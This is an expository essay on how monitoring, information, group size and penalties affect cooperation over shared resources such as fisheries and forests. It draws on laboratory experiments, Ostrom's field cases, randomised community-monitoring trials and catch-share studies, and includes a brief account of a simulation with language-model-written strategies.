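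Villena and Zecchetto attribute the difference to imitation. As long as the total is below 144, whoever puts in the most earns the most, and students who can see individual earnings are tempted to copy that person. Suppose the total is 128, so each token earns 16 in suitable units. A student with 12 tokens in the resource earns 192 and sees another with 20 tokens earn 320. If he switches to 20 as well, the total rises to 136 and each token earns only 8. He then earns 160, less than before, and so does the student he copied. Students who see only the total can't copy the top earner because they don't know who that is.

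The evidence for this effect is thin. There were only three groups of each kind, and the group averages over all 20 rounds overlapped between the two kinds. Villena and Zecchetto report a difference significant at the 0.1% level, but they averaged the groups of each kind together and treated each round as an observation. This tests whether these six groups differed consistently, but it is weaker evidence about whether other groups would. There are only 20 ways to split six groups into two sets of three, so a two-sided test that ranks the group averages could not give a p-value below 0.1.

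The result for groups that see only the total has better support. In *Does information matter in the commons?*, Apesteguia (2006) had 12 groups of six play a similar game for 50 rounds. All players saw the group total and their own payoffs, but only half of the groups knew the formula that linked the two. At the selfish equilibrium, each player invests 20 units and earns 279 a round, compared with 531 if the group maximizes its joint income. The groups that knew the formula invested an average of 19.3 units per player and the others 18.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

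In both experiments, the students knew roughly or exactly when the game would end, so standard theory predicts selfish play regardless of what they could see. Neither experiment tests a trigger strategy in a game without a known end.

*Monitoring and punishment networks in an experimental common pool resource dilemma* (Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori, 2019) reports that Cox and Stoddard (2015) found the same level of cooperation in a public goods game whether players saw individual contributions or only the total. But the groups in that experiment changed, so players had little chance to respond to a particular person. Janssen reports that in most studies, more detail about others' actions lowers cooperation because it exposes free riders, while information about who is willing to cooperate raises it.

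### People who cooperate if others do

Many people in these experiments are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as they expect others to do the same. They get most of the information they want from the group average, since they can respond to it without knowing who did what.

In Villena and Zecchetto's experiment, the average effort of the others was the best predictor of how a player changed his own effort, even when he could see individual choices. In groups that saw only the total, a typical player closed about half of the gap between himself and the others' average each round. Some players hardly reacted, while others copied the average almost exactly. If everyone only copied the average, the group's total would stay about where it started. But players also moved towards the effort that would have earned them the most given the others' last total, which pulled the group towards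 128.

Copying the average may reflect caution or a wish to fit in rather than a willingness to cooperate. But even real conditional cooperation can break down if a few people never cooperate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fishers always overfish. Each of the other 900 limits his catch if the share of fishers who did so last season reached his personal minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If all 900 limit their catch in the first season, the share is 90%. That is high enough for only nine tenths of the 900, so the share falls to 81% in the second season and to 48% by the seventh. This happens without anyone trying to punish anyone else, and the decline is just as fast among 10,000 fishers with the same proportion of overfishers.

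Conditional cooperators can deter a selfish fisher, but only in a small group. If he overfishes once, the share of fishers showing restraint falls by 1/N. In response, an average of about 0.9 other fishers stop showing restraint the next season, about 0.81 the season after, and so on. At δ = 0.9, he gains 0.4 − 1/N from overfishing and loses about 4.3/N in total, so the loss exceeds the gain only in groups of up to about 13. In a group of 1,000, he gains 0.399 and loses 0.004. A trigger strategy can still deter him in a large group if the average is exact, because everyone reacts to even the smallest drop.

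### Hiding players from one another

If conditional cooperators become discouraged when they see others take too much, hiding what others take could help for a while. Janssen tested this with 22 groups of five students, who moved figures around an on-screen grid and collected tokens worth two cents each. An empty cell's chance of growing a new token was highest, at 1% a second, when all its neighbours had tokens. A group that harvested carefully could collect about 665 tokens in a four-minute period.

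In some groups, students saw the whole grid and everyone's harvest. In others, they saw only the area within six cells of their own figure, including the harvests of any players inside it. These students knew less than the fishers in the running example because they didn't have the group total.

In the first period, groups with a limited view collected more tokens than groups with a full view, though the difference was significant only at the 8% level. Janssen suggests that students with a limited view took longer to notice that others were harvesting fast. The advantage didn't last, because in periods without communication the harvest of groups with a limited view fell by about 30 tokens from one period to the next. The harvest of groups with a full view fell by 6 tokens, which was not statistically significant.

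When students could chat for four minutes before each period, groups with a full view improved by about 52 tokens per period, and groups with a limited view by about 20. Both agreed on similar rules, such as dividing up the grid and leaving isolated tokens so that the area around them could regrow. Students with a limited view broke the rules more often and took more isolated tokens when nobody was close enough to see them do it.

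In *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) added 22 groups that could chat only while harvesting, so writing a message took time away from the harvest. Students with a limited view could read messages only from players near them. The number of messages per group in each period fell from about 50 to about 9. Chat still improved the harvest, but by much less.

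Restricting chat had a larger effect than restricting the view. Among groups with the same kind of chat, Janssen and colleagues found no significant difference between full and limited views in how much chat improved the harvest. Half of the groups in this analysis came from the earlier experiment, so it is not an independent test, and the importance of visibility remains uncertain.

A group may need only a few messages to harvest more. In the group that improved most with restricted chat, the average harvest rose from 325 to 524 tokens after the students exchanged only 14 messages over three periods. They mostly urged one another to wait and share. Groups that did well often combined promises with statements about what everyone should do.

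### Who can see and punish whom

Players who can observe individuals can also punish them, but this doesn't necessarily make the group better off. Shreedhar and colleagues studied this with 172 students in London, who played 15 rounds in groups of four that were reshuffled every round. Each student could take up to 25 tokens' worth from a common resource. The group did best if everyone took 10, but selfish players would take 16. Afterwards, students could pay one token to take three away from someone whose choice they had seen.

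| Whom each player could see and punish | Average tokens taken | Average punishment points received | Players punished in a typical round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three others | 15.4 | 11.7 | 46% |
| Two neighbours, who could also see and punish him | just under 15 | 6.7 | 44% |
| One neighbour, who could not see or punish him | just under 15 | 2.6 | 14% |

Students took about the same amount in all three arrangements, not far below the selfish level. They mostly punished people who had taken more than 10 tokens. When everyone could punish everyone, they spent so much on punishment that they earned less on average than selfish players would have earned without it. Earnings were slightly higher in the two arrangements where students could see and punish fewer people.

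Students underestimated how much others would take, especially when they could see only one or two people. Students with this limited view guessed two to three tokens lower than those who saw everyone, but they took no less themselves. Conditional cooperators with these more optimistic expectations would have taken less.

Each student could punish exactly those he could see, so the experiment can't separate the effect of observing people from that of punishing them. Its groups also changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation or benefit later from having punished someone. Shreedhar and colleagues describe an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues that comes closer. Everyone saw all contributions to a public good, and the researchers varied only who could punish whom. This changed how much people contributed and punished, but not how well off the groups were overall.

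In another experiment, by De Geest and colleagues and cited by Shreedhar and colleagues, members of one group could observe and punish none, some or all of a group of poachers. Even members who could see every poacher did not fully deter poaching, because they set penalties too low and were unwilling to punish small amounts of poaching. Information about individuals therefore helps only if somebody is willing to impose a large enough penalty. The calculations for random auditing in the fishery assumed that such a penalty would be automatic.

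Rewards may avoid some of the waste of punishment. The title of *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring* states that rewards can sustain cooperation even when people can't observe one another perfectly. Sugaya and Wolitzky's work on bad apples suggests that in large groups where some people never cooperate, the money for rewards would have to come from outside the group.

### Two, four and ten players

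In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), Vespa, Weidman and Wilson varied the number of players. After each round, a player learned only whether all the others had cooperated. This is almost the same yes-or-no signal that Sugaya and Wolitzky use in their opening example, where it can support cooperation in a group of any size.

If everyone cooperated, each player got $20. A player who defected while all the others cooperated got $20 plus X, where X was $9 or $1. If at least one of the others defected, a player got $11 for defecting and $11 minus X for cooperating. After each round, the game continued with probability 75%, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.75.

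Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. Someone who tries to cooperate gives up X in the first round. If all the others also try, he gains $9 in every later round compared with general defection. He can expect three later rounds, so this is worth $27. Trying therefore pays if the probability that all the others will also try is above X/27. If he thinks that each of them will try independently with probability p, he needs

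p^(N−1) > X/27.

With X at $9, p must be above 33% for two players and above 69% for four. With X at $1, p must be above 33% for four players and above 69% for ten. Vespa and colleagues chose payoffs that made these thresholds match so they could test whether a lower cost of cooperating makes up for a larger group.

| Players (N) | Cost of cooperating (X) | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in later rounds |
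|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 18% |

The results come from the last five of 20 games, after the students had gained experience. When cooperating cost $9, increasing the group from two to four almost eliminated cooperation. In groups of ten, a good number of students still tried to cooperate, but nobody saw all nine others do so in those games.

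The required confidence predicts cooperation in later rounds fairly well. Cooperation rates are similar in the two versions that require 33% confidence, and lower in the two that require 69%. The required confidence is a worse predictor for first rounds, where people were much more willing to try if trying cost only $1, even though the larger group made failure more likely.

Cooperation was an equilibrium in all four versions, and the signal was free of error, so players couldn't cheat unnoticed. The larger groups failed because too few players expected everyone else to cooperate.

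The same calculation applies to the running fishery example with an exact average, a δ of 0.9 and permanent punishment. A fisher who tries to cooperate gives up 0.4 − 1/N this season and gains 5.4 later if all the others also cooperate. In a group of ten, he must believe that each of the others is at least 73% likely to cooperate. This rises to 97.4% with 100 fishers and 99.7% with 1,000. So although a δ of 0.4 is enough in theory to sustain cooperation among any number of fishers, a large fishery may never start cooperating, even if its members are much more patient than that. This calculation assumes that each fisher treats the others' decisions as independent. If they all follow a leader or a well-known custom, he may only need to be confident about that leader or custom.

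Talking can create this confidence. Vespa and colleagues repeated the version with four players and a $9 cost, but let the players exchange messages before the game. First-round cooperation rose from 4% to 95%, and cooperation in later rounds rose from less than 1% to 80%. When they changed the discount rate so that cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, chat no longer made a difference. Talking therefore helped players coordinate on cooperation, but it didn't replace the incentive to cooperate. It may not help as much in a group of 1,000, where each person would have to be convinced that the 999 others would cooperate.

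### Strangers and software agents

Larger groups can also cooperate less even when each interaction involves only two people. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and trust among strangers*, had people repeatedly choose whether to help an anonymous partner, who changed over time. Someone who helped had to trust that a different stranger would help him later. They found less cooperation in large groups than in small ones, although group size affected neither monitoring nor the payoffs from cooperation. Full cooperation was possible in theory in every version, so trust was again the obstacle.

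Camera and colleagues then introduced tokens that had no value of their own, and cooperation stayed stable as groups grew. A person who helps receives a token in return and no longer has to rely on the goodwill of the whole group. This solution suits exchanges between two people better than a fishery, where one person's restraint benefits everyone and there is no single partner to give a token in return.

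Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested much larger groups by replacing people with programs written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The programs saw how many players had cooperated, but not which ones. They played a public goods game, a game where half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that regrows. Three models each wrote selfish and public-spirited strategies. When every member used a public-spirited strategy, those from two of the models managed the resource well even in groups of 256. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy higher earners' choice of model and of a selfish or public-spirited attitude. On a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, groups of four reached 65% in the public goods game, 57% in the disaster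 game and 91% in the resource game. Groups of 64 reached 4%, 23% and 15%, and over 80% of users ended up with selfish strategies. The copying resembles the imitation of high earners in Villena and Zecchetto's experiment. But the programs had the same kind of information at every group size, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of seeing only the total. The incentives in the public goods game also changed with group size, since a contributor got back half of the contribution in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64.

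### Comparing collective and targeted penalties

Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory predicts that in a large group with noisy outcomes, penalizing individuals will work far better than penalizing everyone. The experiments above don't test this prediction. Those in which people share a resource or a common payoff have at most ten people per group and don't vary group size and information together. Their totals and signals are also exact, but the theory's pessimistic results depend on slips or measurement errors.

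A direct test could use the fishery example, with a 10% chance that each player's choice is reversed and a 10% chance that the game ends after each round. In one version, players would see the number of restrained catches and could punish only by overfishing together. In the other, a computer would have a 10% chance of checking each player and would fine him 5 if his catch was not restrained. The fine equals about nine rounds of income, so players would need a starting balance to pay it.

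In theory, both versions can sustain restraint in groups of ten. Collective punishment requires 1/(1−δ) to be at least 4, and here it is 10. In groups of 100, collective punishment requires 1/(1−δ) to be at least 500, but random checks still work. The theory therefore predicts a large difference between the two versions in groups of 100 and a much smaller one in groups of ten.

Testing five groups for each combination of group size and penalty would require 1,100 people. Vespa and colleagues recruited 520 for their whole study, and Villena and Zecchetto recruited 48.

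If random checks did better in the larger groups, the reason could still be unclear. An automatic fine gives a player a reason to restrain himself whatever he expects the others to do, but collective punishment gives him one only if he expects them to cooperate. Groups of 100 might therefore fail under collective punishment because of mistrust, as Vespa and colleagues' groups did, even if the slips were not a problem. Running the collective version with and without slips would help separate the two explanations. Without slips, 100 players with this δ could in theory sustain full restraint, so if they still failed, the likely cause would be mistrust rather than a noisy count.

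## How existing commons monitor individuals, and at what cost

In laboratory experiments the experimenter decides what players see, but fishers, herders and farmers have to decide for themselves what to monitor and who will pay for it. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared groups that had shared a resource for generations with groups that had failed. In the lasting groups, monitors watched individual users as well as the condition of the resource. The monitors were users themselves or answerable to them, and penalties started small and rose with the seriousness of the offence and with repeat offences.

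### Neighbours and detectives

One of Ostrom's cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. The local cooperative then spent about a decade working out a system of turns. Each September the fishers list everyone entitled to fish and all the usable sites, then draw lots for starting sites. The sites are far enough apart that nets at one don't block the fish from reaching the next. Each boat moves one site east every day from September to January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets the same chances at the migrating fish.

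Fishers at Alanya take turns at the good sites and enforce the turns themselves, so nobody has to add up the catch or hire an inspector. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site arrives early, and if he finds another boat there, he knows whose it is. The others back him because they want their own turns respected. Each fisher checks one site a day, so the number of observations grows with the number of fishers. They check where a boat is, which is far easier to see than how much it has caught. Ostrom rated the arrangement as fragile, though, partly because it had little official backing.

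The Japanese mountain villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka put more resources into monitoring and kept it up for centuries. Their households cut fodder, thatch and wood on common land, and the village set the dates when cutting could begin. The political scientist Margaret McKean, whose research Ostrom drew on, found that the villages employed "detectives" who patrolled the commons on horseback in pairs. In some villages all the eligible men took turns at the job. For a minor offence, a detective could demand cash and sake on the spot, which gave him a reason to look hard for offenders. For a more serious offence, the village took the offender's harvest, tools and horse until he paid a fine. Persistent offenders faced ostracism and finally banishment.

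Light first penalties make sense if honest users sometimes slip. In the running example, where one catch in ten goes wrong by accident, a fisher who means to overfish is nine times as likely to be over the limit at a single inspection as one who doesn't. With 1,000 well-meaning fishers and only a handful of cheats, most of those an inspector catches overfished by accident. But a cheat is 729 times as likely as a well-meaning fisher to be over the limit at three inspections out of three. A village can therefore start with a fine of a bottle of sake and save banishment for repeat offenders, but it has to keep a record for each person.

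Officials who know the offender can also take circumstances into account. A former detective told McKean that one year, when the opening date came too late for the vegetable crop, he caught a large party of villagers cutting poles early. The village settled for a donation to the school.

Watching individuals doesn't save a commons if the group can't control who joins. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns hauling large nets from the beach, where everyone could see a breach of the rotation. But nobody managed to stop people from adding nets, and the number grew until most of the profit was gone.

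### Seven thousand maple syrup producers

All these groups are small enough for people to know one another, but the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is too large for that. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe it as a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. Its members face the same dilemma as the fishers, because holding back sales keeps the price up for everyone.

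The federation monitors each member's sales. A producer who breaks the rules can have his sugar shack searched and his syrup impounded, face fines and legal action, and eventually lose his farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky see no sign that individual producers hold back because they fear starting a price war, and they think the same is true of Ostrom's farmers, fishers and herders.

This fits the theory for large groups. If 7,000 producers had the fishery's payoffs and slips and saw only an exact total, the bound from the 2023 paper would require them to discount the future by no more than about 0.2% a year. Auditing a random 5% of them each season, the rate that worked under random auditing, would take about 350 visits. But the federation still relies on Hume's magistrates, because its legal powers to search and seize come from the province. A voluntary association of the same size would have the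 records but couldn't impose the penalties.

### Paying for a guard

Villages that hire a guard need every household to help pay him, so households can free ride on the monitoring itself. *Group Size and Collective Action* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2001) studies this problem among elected village councils that manage community forests in the Kumaon region of the Indian Himalaya. A council can pay a guard to patrol the forest and report anyone who cuts or grazes illegally.

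In their model, a small village has trouble funding monitoring because its council can't hire a tenth of a guard and has to split a full wage among few households. A larger village can split the wage among more households, but it has more trouble keeping those that haven't paid from using the forest, and a household that can use the forest anyway has little reason to contribute.

A simple example with made-up numbers shows why the middle can win. Suppose a protected forest is worth 4 a year to each household and a guard costs 80. In a village of N households, suppose a household that refuses to pay loses only a fraction 1 − N/100 of its benefit, because exclusion gets leakier as N grows. The most the council can collect is then

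N × 4 × (1 − N/100).

| Households | Most each will pay | Most the council can collect | Can it afford a guard costing 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 36 | no |
| 30 | 2.8 | 84 | yes |
| 50 | 2.0 | 100 | yes |
| 70 | 1.2 | 84 | yes |
| 90 | 0.4 | 36 | no |

In this example only villages of 28 to 72 households get a guard. A cheaper guard or better fences would widen the range at both ends.

Agrawal and Goyal compared the prediction with data on 28 councils and found that middle-sized groups were the most likely to provide monitoring. The sample is small, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) object in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* that the relationship came from plotting collective action against group size without controlling for other factors.

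Yang and colleagues studied the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, which in 2001 began paying about 1,100 rural households to guard about 40,000 hectares of forest against illegal logging. The reserve's administration put the households into groups of one to 16, assigned each group a parcel of forest, and let the groups organise their own patrols.

The penalties combine collective and targeted punishment. If inspectors find illegal logging in a parcel, every household in the group loses part of its payment, but if the group has reported the culprit, only the culprit is penalized. The administration only needs to detect stumps, and the shared penalty gives the people living nearest to the forest a reason to find out who cut the trees. Anyone who reports illegal logging also gets a cash reward. Because each group has at most 16 households, the penalty avoids most of the dilution that makes collective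 punishment ineffective among thousands.

Effort per household was highest in groups of eight or nine, at 9.2 days of labour a year, or roughly 80 days for the whole group. Forest cover also grew most in groups of nine, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007. The published coefficients imply a gain of about 9% for parcels with a single household and 10% for those with 16, so forest cover still grew when the group size was poorly chosen, though by less.

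Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects of group size. Each extra household made members more likely to skip patrols, but it also made groups more likely to punish those who skipped. Their estimates imply that the stricter enforcement offset only about a third of the extra free riding. They also assume that each effect has the same strength at every group size, which can't produce a peak. Their explanation is therefore plausible, but the data don't establish it. Households with strong ties to local leaders put in 54% less labour than others, apparently because loggers stayed away from their parcels.

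### Which groups get studied

Nobody assigned the Kumaon villages their size, so the larger ones may also be older or richer, or have bigger forests, and any of these could help them pay a guard. Size can also result from success, because families leave a village whose forest is gone. At Wolong, the administration gave distant parcels to larger groups and paid them slightly more. Yang and colleagues checked that neither distance nor payment explained the peak, but they couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured. They expect the best size to vary from place to place, and Wolong had unusually generous funding and close official supervision, so its best size of nine households can't be assumed to hold for fisheries.

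Ostrom's long-lived commons are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that survived. If monitors were just as common in the groups that failed, finding them in most of the survivors would not be evidence that they help. Her failed cases partly address this, since most of them lacked effective monitoring and penalties. But groups that get along well may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to restrain themselves, so monitoring may appear more effective than it is.

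In 2013 Yang and colleagues wrote that nobody had run a randomised field experiment in this area. A few years later, the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP) funded six experiments that randomised monitoring but not group size.

### Reports on the resource

In the trials, outside organisations or governments introduced community monitoring in randomly chosen places. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues combined the results from 400 communities with monitoring and 347 without. Purohit describes the trial designs in a brief with the same title.

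| Country | Resource | Main threat | How researchers measured use or damage | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | groundwater | drought, overuse | electricity used by wells | 80 | 40 |
| China | surface water | pollution by individuals and industry | pollutants in the water | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | groundwater | drought, overuse | electricity used by wells, water quality | 81 | 80 |
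| Liberia | forest | overcutting by residents | deforestation | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | forest | extraction by outsiders | deforestation | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | forest | overcutting by residents | deforestation, forest quality | 60 | 50 |

The monitors mostly reported on the resource, not on named users. They received training and pay, and their findings went to residents through flyers or meetings, and usually to whoever managed the resource. According to EGAP's *Round III*, all six projects relied on information, scrutinising local managers and telling administrators and users what was happening. The projects didn't add a schedule of fines.

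Most communities took up the monitoring and kept it going for a year. Across the six countries, it led to modest reductions in use of the resource and modest increases in people's knowledge and satisfaction. Use fell most where overuse had been worst. Uptake was much lower in Brazil, partly because the organisers had less of a presence there and the measuring equipment didn't work everywhere.

The Peruvian trial in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) best shows how such a programme works. It involved indigenous communities that averaged 486 people and about 6,500 hectares. Each community in the programme chose three monitors, who received monthly satellite alerts on a smartphone and were paid for one patrol a month. The community then decided whether to confront the loggers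 or call the authorities. Outsiders did most of the clearing, often under deals that individual residents kept secret from the rest of the community.

In the first year the programme saved an estimated 8.4 hectares of forest per community, about half the area lost in communities without it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.4 hectares saved to 2.6 hectares of extra loss. In the second year the estimated saving fell to 3.3 hectares, possibly because a government campaign against coca growing had reduced clearing in the communities without monitors.

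These figures imply that an unmonitored community lost around 16 hectares in the first year, or a quarter of one percent of its land. That loss would barely have changed a figure for total forest cover. People learned from the alerts and patrols where the trees had fallen, which is a step towards finding out who felled them. The monitors also improved, and by the end of the first year they were filing twice as many reports a month without walking further.

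Residents came to see the monitors as in charge of the forest and became less willing to help pay for community patrols. Slough and colleagues conclude that the programme turned patrolling from a duty that everyone could shirk into a paid job. They also note that satellite alerts alone have not been shown to reduce deforestation globally or in Latin America. The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of the training and wages. The training, wages and phones were the expensive part of the programme.

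*Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia* (Christensen, Hartman and Samii, 2021) found that residents became better informed and more involved, but forest use and deforestation did not change. Giving households more say did not increase conservation because they did not want more of it. The paper argues that people would need compensation for leaving the forest alone. *Improving conservation payments* (Christensen, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Liberian programme that pays communities and tests ways to direct the money to threatened forests and keep local elites from capturing it. In Uganda, researchers also tracked forests that nobody monitored and found signs that cutting had moved there instead of stopping.

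Who receives monitoring reports may matter more than who writes them. *Leadership accountability in community based forest management* describes an experiment in Ethiopia in which monitoring of local leaders by community members did not improve the forest, but monitoring from above did, because the leaders worked harder. Reports often reach nobody with the power to act. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* describes reports that piled up in many places and were rarely used, and many programmes that ended when their funding did.

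The six trials are mildly discouraging for a group that sees only its average. Communities in the trials had more information than that, because paid monitors went to look and each community got its own report, often with the location of the damage. The effects within a year were still modest. The trials didn't compare announcing a single average with reporting on individuals, so we can only guess how much less the average would have achieved.

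### Closing the season at a total catch

Fishery regulators sometimes act on a total alone, by closing the season once the fleet's combined landings reach a limit. This can protect the stock without any record of who caught what, because the regulator stops everyone at once instead of having to persuade each fisher to take less. The closure is also simple to enforce, since a patrol can see that any boat still fishing is breaking the rule.

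The limit leaves each fisher free to take as much of the total as he can before the others do, which is known as the race to fish. Suppose 1,000 boats may land 10,000 tonnes in total, and each catches one tonne a day. The season then lasts ten days and every boat lands ten tonnes. If one skipper buys gear that doubles his daily catch, he lands almost 20 tonnes, and the season ends about a quarter of an hour sooner. If all of them buy it, the season lasts five days and each boat still lands ten tonnes, but every skipper has to pay for the gear.

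The race to fish also makes it harder for the regulator to act on the total catch in time. If landing reports arrive two days late, the original fleet exceeds its limit by 20% before the regulator can close the season, and the faster fleet exceeds it by 40%.

The halibut season off British Columbia shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990, as 435 licensed boats competed for a fixed total catch. Crews fished around the clock in any weather, and processors froze most of the fish because it all arrived together. In 1991 the government gave each boat a share of the total. A skipper could no longer gain by being first, and the season lengthened to more than 200 days. Boats could then land fresh fish, which sold for more.

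In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that didn't, before and after the change. They found strong evidence that the shares lengthened fishing seasons there too.

The evidence that individual quotas protect fish stocks is weaker. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined more than 11,000 fisheries and found that, by 2003, the proportion that had collapsed was about half as large among those with individual quotas as among the rest. But governments introduced these quotas mostly in rich countries with good fisheries science, and they nearly always set an enforced limit on the total catch at the same time. Many of the other fisheries had no such limit, so part of the difference probably comes from limiting the total catch rather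 than dividing it among boats.

Individual quotas end the race to fish, but they tempt fishers to land fish without reporting them, or to throw back small ones and keep the quota for fish that sell better. Regulators therefore need a record for every boat. In British Columbia, independent observers weigh each halibut landing at the dock. This misses fish thrown overboard, so since 2006 boats have also had to carry an observer or cameras. Reviewers compare a random tenth of the footage with the skipper's logbook, and if the two disagree, the skipper may have to pay for them to watch the rest. This is random auditing much as the theory describes it, and the fishers pay most of the cost. In the United States, the government can charge quota holders up to 3% of the value of the fish they land to cover running and enforcing a programme of this kind.
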